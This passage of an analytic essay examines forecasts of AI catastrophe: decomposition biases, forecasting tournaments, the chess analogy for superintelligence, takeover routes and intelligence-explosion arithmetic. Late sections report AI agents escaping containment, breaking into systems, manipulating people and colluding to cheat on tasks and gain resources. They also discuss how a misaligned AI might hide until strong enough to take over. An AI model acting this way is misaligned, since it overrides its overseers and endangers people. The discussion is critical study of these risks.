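The effect also works in reverse, so dividing up the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of extinction should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk, while Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive should lower it, even if neither list contains any new information about AI.

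Omitting branches and dividing categories can push the same person's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster, after unlimited reflection, would give each of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories a 2% chance, for a total risk of 10%.

- She first considers all five categories separately, each with a vivid scenario. The detail makes each seem a little more likely, so she gives each 3%. Her total is 15%.
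- She instead sees only two of the categories, plus "any other way". She gives the two categories 2% each. The third line should get 6%, but she gives it 3%. Her total is 7%.

Her opinions about AI are the same in both cases, but her estimate doubles because of the list. She could discover this by estimating both ways, as Carlsmith did when he reversed his premises. Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 1,000 possible futures end in each kind of catastrophe may therefore give more consistent answers than asking for percentages.

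### When splitting a problem improves accuracy

These experiments show that people's estimates depend on how a question is divided, but not whether dividing it makes the answer more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this with 280 people and ten quantities that could be looked up, such as the number of car accidents in America each year. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied.

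Splitting a question into parts helped a great deal with five of the six very large quantities. People who guessed the number of car accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while people who estimated the parts were wrong by a factor of 1.9. But splitting made the answers worse for three of the four small quantities. Direct guesses at the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year were wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with 47 when people estimated the parts. People had been just as unsure about the parts of that question as about the whole.

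MacGregor and Armstrong think very large numbers cause trouble because people have no sense of how large they are. One of Armstrong's earlier papers misprinted the number of cards a Philadelphia radio station received from the public as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

They list three conditions that favour splitting:

1. The whole is hard to estimate.
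2. The parts are easier.
3. The errors in the parts don't all lean the same way.

AI risk clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because nobody has experience of the later stages of a takeover. The third is also doubtful, because someone who is too pessimistic about alignment is probably too pessimistic about containing a misaligned AI. If each of Carlsmith's six values were too high by a fifth, the product would be about three times too high (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). If three were too high by a fifth and three too low by a fifth, the product would be only about 12% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of this research, likewise warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

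Estimating a number of accidents also differs from estimating the probability that something will happen. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, finds almost no experimental evidence on multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research, which found that researchers had rarely compared forecasts split into smaller questions with direct forecasts. According to the review, splitting can make a forecast worse if the smaller questions are less familiar than the original or if answering so many tires people out.

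The post proposes a test that would take less than six hours. Four forecasters would make about 70 forecasts, choosing at random whether to split each question. A test that small could detect only a large difference, but even that would be useful, since Yudkowsky and Kaufman have mostly argued from individual cases.

### Questions with dates

Forecasters who can't say whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 may still be able to say what they expect to see before then. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose members include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, developed a method for finding those earlier events. An expert draws a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that would make catastrophe more or less likely, each worded so that people can later check whether it happened. The expert then estimates the risk of catastrophe if an event happens and if it doesn't.

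A good question is one whose answer would change the forecaster's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and considers two questions.

| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
| Question B | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |

Both rows average to the original 1%, as they must. The answer to Question A will probably be no, but the question is worth more because a yes would matter so much.

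FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions, such as whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years between 2023 and 2030, and whether people would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it was seeking power. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction given different answers to such questions. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 from FRI's question trees was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

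Eight people is a small sample, and "informative" here means that the forecasters expect to change their minds. Whether they should depends on how well they understand the link between the early event and extinction, which nobody can check. The trees can also leave out routes that no expert thought of, just as Fischhoff's diagrams left out parts of the car. Even so, a forecaster who says in advance that an event would raise their estimate from 1% to 5.5% has specified a step that a p(doom) estimate alone leaves unspecified.

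### The tournament and its results

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts on particular dangers estimated the chances of various catastrophes, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. The median estimates for catastrophes caused by AI by 2100 were as follows.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
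| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Under the rules, a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people counted as extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

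Months of argument did little to bring the groups' views closer together. One participant later complained that the organisers hadn't designed the tournament for working through particular disagreements. That mattered most for AI, where people disagreed about fundamentals.

Some of the questions had near-term deadlines, and FRI scored them in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

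The experts did better on these questions, but that doesn't establish that their 3% is closer to the truth than 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions, and FRI found no clear link between a person's accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

The scores are more useful for seeing which part of a forecast needs to change. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI would exist by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that such AI would cause extinction if it existed, for a total of 0.38%. Even if the recent pace of progress persuaded this person that such AI was certain, the total would rise only to 1.9%. To go higher, they would also have to change their mind about what happens after it arrives, which is where Good Judgment's superforecasters had mainly differed from Carlsmith.

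FRI then looked for the source of the disagreement in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which brought together 22 people from the two extremes. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds.

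Neither group changed its views much during the study. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

An event can be important to both sides without bringing them closer. If an evaluator found such an AI, a concerned expert might go from 20% to 25% and a sceptic from 0.12% to 1%. The sceptic's estimate would be about eight times as high as before, but the gap would have grown from about 20 points to 24. To narrow the gap, the event would have to be one that the two sides interpret differently, or one whose absence would reassure the expert.

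The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Those outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that many sceptics doubted that AI would cause a disaster this century, not that it ever could, so an argument about whether AI could defeat humanity at all would not address much of their disagreement with the concerned group.

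### Graded losses

More recent forecasts cover harms of different sizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), these systems estimate the probability of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss, roughly a billion deaths, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

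The size of the loss matters a great deal when comparing forecasts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. That forecast and the 0.5% forecast could both be right, because the survey counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, and included harms such as the collapse of democratic norms.

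A graded scale of losses has two advantages. Researchers will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. They can also check whether the answers are consistent, since any event that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the larger loss can't be more likely than the smaller one. On one prediction site, traders once put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The error is small, but people can spot it without knowing anything about AI.

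Anyone who accepts the Outlook's figures must also put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2050 below 5%, because extinction would include the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's estimate is incompatible with the AI forecasters' figures, even though they weren't asked about extinction.

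Turning the ceiling into an estimate requires another conditional probability, the chance that a disaster which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. The tournament's medians imply about 18% for the superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25% for the experts (3 ÷ 12), though dividing medians gives only a rough guide. Multiplying the Outlook's figure for 2050 by these values would put the chance of extinction below about 0.9% or 1.3%. The Outlook doesn't include this conditional probability, and forecasts of small accidents are of little use in estimating it.

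Extrapolating from small losses to large ones is also unreliable. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050. Reaching a billion deaths takes six tenfold increases. The chance of a disaster that large depends on how quickly the probability falls with each increase:

| Each tenfold increase divides the probability by | Chance of a billion deaths |
|---|---|
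| 1.5 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.07% |

Several years of data on small disasters might narrow this range if large disasters were just bigger versions of small ones, which may be roughly true for accidents and misuse. But a misaligned AI that planned to take over would have a reason to avoid small attacks, since they would alert people before it was ready. There could then be few small disasters and still a substantial risk of a very large one. Small disasters might also make governments more careful, so a decade with many accidents could leave the world at lower risk of extinction. And an AI that took permanent control without killing many people would cause an existential catastrophe that ranked low on a scale based on deaths.

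If the AI forecasters accurately predict the number of smaller disasters over the next ten years, people will have good reason to trust their forecasts of such disasters. But Hubinger could have expected the same number, so their success wouldn't show that his estimate of extinction risk was too high.

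## Predicting a takeover without saying how it happens

Evan Hubinger estimates the probability of extinction from AI but doesn't explain how it would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people can be confident that humans would lose to a misaligned superintelligence without such an explanation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They don't know what moves it would make, but they are "still quite sure it would wipe the floor with you".

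### The chess argument

The argument has three premises.

1. People can expect a much stronger player to win, even if they can't predict its moves.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would be a much stronger player than humanity.
3. The world offers such a player enough ways to win.

An answer on the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, defends the first premise. As with Deep Blue, a weaker player can't predict Stockfish's moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. If Stockfish has a 99% chance of winning and 1,000 equally likely ways to do it, each way has about a 0.1% chance. A spectator can therefore be almost sure that Stockfish will win and that any particular guess about its moves is wrong.

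The spectator's 99% is based on Stockfish's record of beating many people. Nobody has watched a superintelligence fight a civilisation, so confidence about who would win has to come from the second and third premises.

The third premise is easy to overlook because chess gives a strong player many chances to win. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, any careful adult can force a draw, however clever the opponent is.

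In *the basic reasons i expect agi ruin*, Rob Bensinger quotes a listener who thought Yudkowsky makes so few predictions about the near future because he expects most paths to lead to the same end. Knowing the end wouldn't help him much in predicting which path the world will take. That is reasonable, but it also means that a critic can't test the argument by waiting to see whether the early steps occur.

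The second premise is partly true by definition, but a player can be better at the game and still be in the weaker position.

### When the stronger player starts behind

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, who had also criticised Soares's list of requirements for survival, played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. titotal is an amateur rated about 1,100, and this version of Stockfish was rated at an estimated 3,549. Each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so titotal's chance in an even game was about 1 in 1.3 million.

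When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. titotal avoided bad mistakes and exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because an extra queen counts for more when few other pieces are left. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to discuss the details. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they would have the world's armies on their side, and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers.

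Newer programs are much better at playing from a disadvantage. Several people outside the main project for Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, have built versions of it for such games. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem faced a version that started without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the program moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the event. In March 2026, another version gave up its queen in return for a knight, with results reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also played several matches, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

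| Human side | Program's handicap | Speed | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong players in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | Queen for a knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

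Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, and several other grandmasters failed.

These results support both sides of the argument. For decades, people assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer, but they underestimated how large a handicap skill can overcome. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that a person needs to be close to international master strength just to break even at blitz against the version that starts without a queen. titotal would probably lose to it. But some handicap is always too large, because nobody can win with only a king. The first premise therefore needs a qualification: people can expect a much stronger player to win if it doesn't start too far behind.

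The program's advantage also depended on how much time the players had. Without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2,321 in the slow games and 2,909 at blitz. That difference of almost 600 points changes the odds by a factor of about 30. An AI that could finish a conflict before governments had met to discuss it would have an advantage similar to the program's at blitz. If it had to wait years for factories, people would have much longer to think.

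An advantage is also worth less to someone who can't use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight in chess is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably lose a piece soon. Humanity's armies and factories would be worth little if governments noticed the danger late or couldn't agree on what to do.

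The games can't show how large a handicap a superintelligence would have, and it might not keep one for long. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity if its population and resources quickly came to rival humanity's. His argument doesn't need the first premise, because the AI would win by numbers instead of skill.

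### How the world differs from a chessboard

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real world would favour a superintelligence even more than chess does, because a better understanding helps more in a more complicated game. Their example is a refrigerator design sent back a thousand years. A blacksmith could build the machine from the instructions and still be surprised when it produced cold air, because nobody then knew that a gas cools as it expands. People might likewise carry out an AI's plan without understanding what it would do.

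The refrigerator shows that this is possible when the sender knows a law of nature that the recipients don't. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on AI risk, doubts that many such surprises remain, since physicists roughly know the laws that matter on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no superweapon left to discover in physics. They expect the surprises to come from biology and the human brain, which scientists understand much less. But an AI would have to learn how those work too, and their book doesn't settle how much it could learn by thinking and how much would require slow experiments.

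They also imagine an army from 1825 facing one from 2025, and Aztec warriors watching the first Spanish ships arrive. Neither the 1825 army nor the Aztecs could have said how they would lose, because they had never seen the enemy's weapons. But the army from 2025 would bring weapons that took two centuries of industry to develop, while an AI would still have to acquire its weapons. The Spanish also had help from smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. Their victory is better evidence that a small force can win by recruiting people than that it can win by cleverness alone.

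The first route the book describes is recruiting people, which an AI can do by paying them. A language model with an account on X posted a request for money to rent its own server, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses fears of AI destroying humanity, gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The model's holdings later reached about $51 million on paper.

Complexity doesn't always favour the cleverer player, though. Backgammon is harder to predict than noughts and crosses partly because it uses dice. If an AI won every contest that depended on skill, but luck decided one contest in five at even odds, the AI would win 90% of all contests. A plan that needed ten wins in a row would then succeed only about 35% of the time.

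Chess also prevents people from taking advantage of their numbers. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before they won one. However many grandmasters there are, they can make only one move at a time. In a war, people could cut the power in one place while bombing a data centre in another, and other AIs might help them.

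### The killing in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has two endings. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes one as utopia, at least for Americans, and the other as total annihilation. In the second ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels until people are in its way. The scenario describes the killing in two sentences, which Wennerberg quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). The AI triggers biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and most people die within hours. Drones then kill the survivors.

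In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that people could build a superintelligence and that it could be misaligned. Kaveh objects that writers who predict a takeover spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how the AI would kill people. They treat the physical world, Kaveh thinks, as if an AI could hack it like a computer. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without someone noticing.

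Archer makes a similar case in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (2026). An army of robots needs mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, all of which people could attack. If the AI killed everyone before it had enough robots, it would have nobody to repair the power grid it ran on.

*AI 2027* partly answers the problem of supplies, because Consensus-1 attacks only after a huge industrial expansion has given it the factories it needs. An AI would have to hide only the final attack, not the expansion. Companies would have good reasons to buy robots and help build them, and governments might welcome the growth.

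If robots began with 1% of the world's industrial output, they would need between six and seven doublings to match today's total. That would take less than two years if their output doubled every three months, about seven years if it doubled every year, and 20 years if it doubled every three years. Kaveh's objection about materials is therefore much stronger against the claim that a takeover will happen in 2030 than against the claim that one will ever happen. A reader who thinks the robot economy would double every year should expect the takeover to come later than 2030 but has no reason to rule it out.

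The objection about detection applies whatever the date. If an attack required preparations at 100 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that none were discovered would be only 37%. If the chance per site were 0.1%, that would rise to 90%. An AI might do better by running the security systems at every site, or much worse if one discovery led investigators to all the others. *AI 2027* doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these numbers.

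Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous power while leaving everybody else's defences much as they are today. People would also have advanced AI, which they could use to detect diseases earlier and protect computers better. Whether those defences would work depends partly on whether the AIs running them were aligned, so this objection leads back to the dispute about alignment.

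Archer also distinguishes between killing a great many people, ending civilisation and causing extinction. He cites a study which estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between America and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave billions alive. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors is a good reason to give extinction a lower probability than mass death, but not to dismiss existential catastrophe, which doesn't require anyone to die.

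### Nanotechnology as a stand-in

A stand-in mechanism is a concrete example used to show that a route exists, without predicting that events will follow it. The best-known one for AI takeover is molecular nanotechnology. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could build machines the size of large molecules, which would assemble other things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. He worked out many of the designs in *Nanosystems* (1992), mostly using carbon structures similar to diamond.

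Nintil quotes the version Yudkowsky gave in 2022. In it, an AI with internet access designs some molecules, orders them from a commercial laboratory and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them. The product builds tiny machines that reproduce, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model". He chose nanotechnology because people had analysed its physical limits in detail, and he expected a real superintelligence to find something at least as good.

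Scientists have long disagreed about whether Drexler's machines could work. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that tools for placing single atoms would be too thick to fit in the space available and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was attacking.

In 2023 titotal reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures in this way and found that most of it was theory and computer simulation. Experimenters had made very little progress, and few were still trying. This is good evidence that ordinary research won't produce such machines soon. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since a lack of funding would also explain the lack of progress.

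People who worry about AI have criticised the example too. Nintil quotes a complaint from 2013 that mentioning nanotechnology adds unnecessary detail and makes the argument sound absurd. The essay then assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that an AI can manipulate people no better than a skilled con artist, and that it can't improve itself much. It still finds plausible dangers from an AI with fast reactions, a perfect memory and better planning. But it also assumes that the AI is trying to make Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed, so its conclusion is only about what such an AI could do.

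Routes to an AI takeover aren't interchangeable, because each one avoids some difficulties and leaves others. This is a problem for the usual reply to doubts about nanotechnology, which is that no particular route matters.

| Route | Difficulty it would avoid | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying microscopic machines | Supply chains and a visible build-up | A technology that nobody has shown to work |
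| An engineered disease | Building an army of robots | A way to reach isolated people, and to run the power grid afterwards |
| Open growth of a robot economy | Secrecy during the build-up | Years of growth, during which people don't stop it |

Nanotechnology would solve Kaveh's problem with materials, since machines that copied themselves out of air and sunlight would need no mines or factories. An advocate who drops nanotechnology has to explain where the materials would come from or how the AI would manage without them. Switching routes whenever a critic raises a difficulty can make every step look easy, even if no single route avoids all the difficulties.

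### Sketches and filler terms

Philosophers of science have studied explanations with missing steps. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as things and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. They call an account with gaps between the stages a mechanism sketch. Craver later warned that scientists often cover the gaps with filler terms. For example, a biologist who writes that one protein "activates" another has reported a change without explaining how it happens, and a reader may mistake the word for an explanation.

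*AI 2027* only sketches the killing. It says the weapons "silently infect almost everyone", but doesn't explain how they escape the notice of every doctor and laboratory in the world. It also says the survivors "are mopped up by drones", but doesn't explain how the drones find people in bunkers and submarines.

Some filler terms do no harm. "The AI obtains money" is vague, but a reader can easily think of several ways it could happen, and one AI has already received money just by asking. "The AI infects almost everyone without anybody noticing" is harder to fill in, because nothing like it has ever happened. To judge how serious a gap is, a reader can try to replace the vague phrase with two or three specific possibilities. If that is easy, the writer has probably left out only detail, but if the reader can't think of any, the writer may have left out the hardest part of the plan.

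Philosophers also distinguish explanations of how something actually happened from explanations of how it could have happened. William Dray, who drew attention to the second kind in the 1950s, thought it was the right answer to someone who believed that an event couldn't have occurred. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story is of this second kind. It can refute the claim that an AI could never kill everyone only if someone fills its gaps with steps that are themselves possible. Even then, it wouldn't support the claim that an AI probably would.

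### How much a failed stand-in should count

If finding a way for an AI to take over should make people more confident that one exists, then looking for one and failing should make them at least slightly less confident. Suppose an argument gives nanotechnology as an example of how an AI could take over, and nanotechnology turns out to be impossible. An advocate can say that it was only an example, but it would be strange if failed examples never mattered, however many there were.

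How much less depends on how good people are at finding routes. Let *p* be the initial probability that some route exists, and let *q* be the chance that a route people propose would work if one does exist. After *n* independent proposals have failed, the probability that a route exists is:

p(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

For someone who starts at 90%, this gives the following results.

| Failed proposals | If *q* is 5% | If *q* is 30% |
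|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 84% | 20% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.7% |

One failed route to takeover would barely weaken the chess argument, whether people are fairly good or bad at finding such routes, so refuting the nanotechnology story wouldn't refute it. Ten failures would greatly weaken the argument if people were fairly good at finding routes, but not if they were bad at it.

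Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use methods that people didn't know were possible, which implies a low value of *q*. A low *q* protects their argument when a stand-in fails, but it also means that a promising stand-in supports the argument less. If *q* is 1% and experts mistakenly approve one in ten of the proposals that wouldn't work, then a proposal they approve has only about a 9% chance of working, even if some route exists. An advocate who dismisses expert rejections because human judgement is too weak can't consistently treat expert approval as confirmation.

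The table is also valid only if the proposals fail for unrelated reasons. If ten versions of the nanotechnology story all failed because of sticky atoms, they would count as roughly one failure. But if nanotechnology, plagues and robot armies all failed because nobody can prepare a worldwide attack in secret, that reason would also count against secret attacks nobody has thought of yet, though not against a robot economy that grew in the open. This makes Kaveh's objections more important than titotal's findings, because they concern materials and secrecy, which many routes need, while titotal examined a single technology.

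### What AI agents did in 2026

Some steps that used to appear only in scenarios have now happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, lists several. In May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI began to escape the systems meant to contain them, and they soon reached the internet. In July agents broke into other companies' systems, and agents manipulated people in a similar incident involving Anthropic's AI. The public learned about the events at OpenAI only at the end of July, and learned in August that they were worse than the company had first suggested. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

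Other steps remain hypothetical.

| Part of the path | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Agents leave a test environment and reach the internet | Yes |
| Agents break into other organisations' systems | Yes |
| Agents manipulate people or get money from them | Yes |
| Agents cooperate to gain resources that nobody meant them to have | Yes |
| An AI survives a determined, worldwide effort to shut it down | No |
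| An AI runs its own power supply and chip factories without people | No |
| An AI builds weapons that could defeat humanity | No |
| An AI takes permanent control of a country or the world | No |

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, which judged that the systems of early 2026 couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. The report came out before the summer's incidents, which are evidence of progress on some of these abilities but don't show that any AI is good enough at them to take over.

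How far the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what that person expected. Suppose a forecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would go on to take over if agents escaped and broke into other systems. If the forecaster had thought such an escape 10% likely, the combined probability was 0.2% and should now rise to 2%. With an escape thought 90% likely, it was already 1.8%, so the rise to 2% is small. In either case, the forecaster would need to have learned something about the later steps to go above 2%.

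The agents' attempts to gain resources are relevant to those later steps. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts such attempts, since computing power and internet access are useful for almost any goal. But agents that seek resources to cheat on a task aren't necessarily planning to replace humanity, and nobody has shown that these were.

The incidents also bear on whether people would discover a rogue AI in time. One reader had told titotal that a malevolent superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. The agents of 2026 were caught while they were far too weak to take over. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that some AIs will misbehave before they can win. The incidents are weaker evidence about a more capable AI that understood the risk of being caught and chose to wait.

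## Missing steps in arguments about fast takeoff

The speed of takeoff largely determines how long people have between catching AI agents like those of 2026 and facing an AI they can't catch. The classic argument for a fast takeoff comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", he wrote, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

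### What Good left open

Good gave a reason to think that the machine could build a better one. An explosion requires three further claims.

1. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
2. Thought is the bottleneck, so a machine that thinks better or faster makes progress faster.
3. Nothing else slows the loop.

Without the first claim, machines could keep designing better machines forever with little total improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its predecessor, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

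The second claim is doubtful because AI researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent thinking and writing code and two spent running experiments. An AI that did the first part 100 times faster would finish the project in just over two months. However fast the AI thought, the experiments would still take two months, so it could never finish the project more than five times faster.

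The third claim covers everything outside the research itself, including the supply of chips and electricity, and whether governments or companies decide to stop.

### Replacing the gap with a number

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned Good's first claim into a quantity that people can try to estimate. They consider what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. The quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency (the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do) doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

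The threshold is 1 because two effects cancel out when *r* = 1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. The table shows the result for two values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.78 times | 2.38 times |
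| Research the AIs can do, compared with before | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.89 times | 1.19 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2 months | 29 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 3.1 years | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times more efficient. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* = 1.2, progress speeds up, but ten doublings still take three years, which is not a fast takeoff by the usual definition. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take about six months at *r* = 1.2 and about two years at *r* = 0.8. Whether *r* exceeds 1 therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes. An argument only that *r* exceeds 1 leaves that time unspecified.

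These figures also assume that research needs only thought. To add a compute bottleneck, suppose that doubling the amount of AI thought, with the same chips for experiments, raises research output by only 52% (a factor of 2^0.6). At *r* = 1.2, each doubling still takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the AIs can now do only 1.52 times as much. Each doubling therefore takes about 18% longer than the last, so progress slows instead of accelerating. At *r* = 0.8, each takes about 57% longer. With a bottleneck of this strength, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.67.

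The strength of the bottleneck is disputed. More efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need, and a better researcher needs fewer experiments. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and testing a method on the largest models requires a lot of hardware.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers can measure past gains in software efficiency reasonably well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Good's argument is about designing better machines, but most of the measured gain came from collecting and filtering text. An AI could probably speed up the filtering, but it is less clear that thinking harder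 would produce much more text worth collecting. The models were also tiny compared with those at leading companies, where the relative contributions of data and model design could be different.

Research effort is harder to measure, because it includes people, their skill and the computers they use for experiments. Suppose software efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled five times, which gives an *r* of 1.2. If the estimate of effort missed some of the growth in computers for experiments, and effort really doubled 7.5 times, *r* would be 0.8. Whether the same history predicts an explosion could therefore depend on how research effort is counted.

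Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software. They got values above 1 for image recognition and below 1 for the chess program Stockfish.

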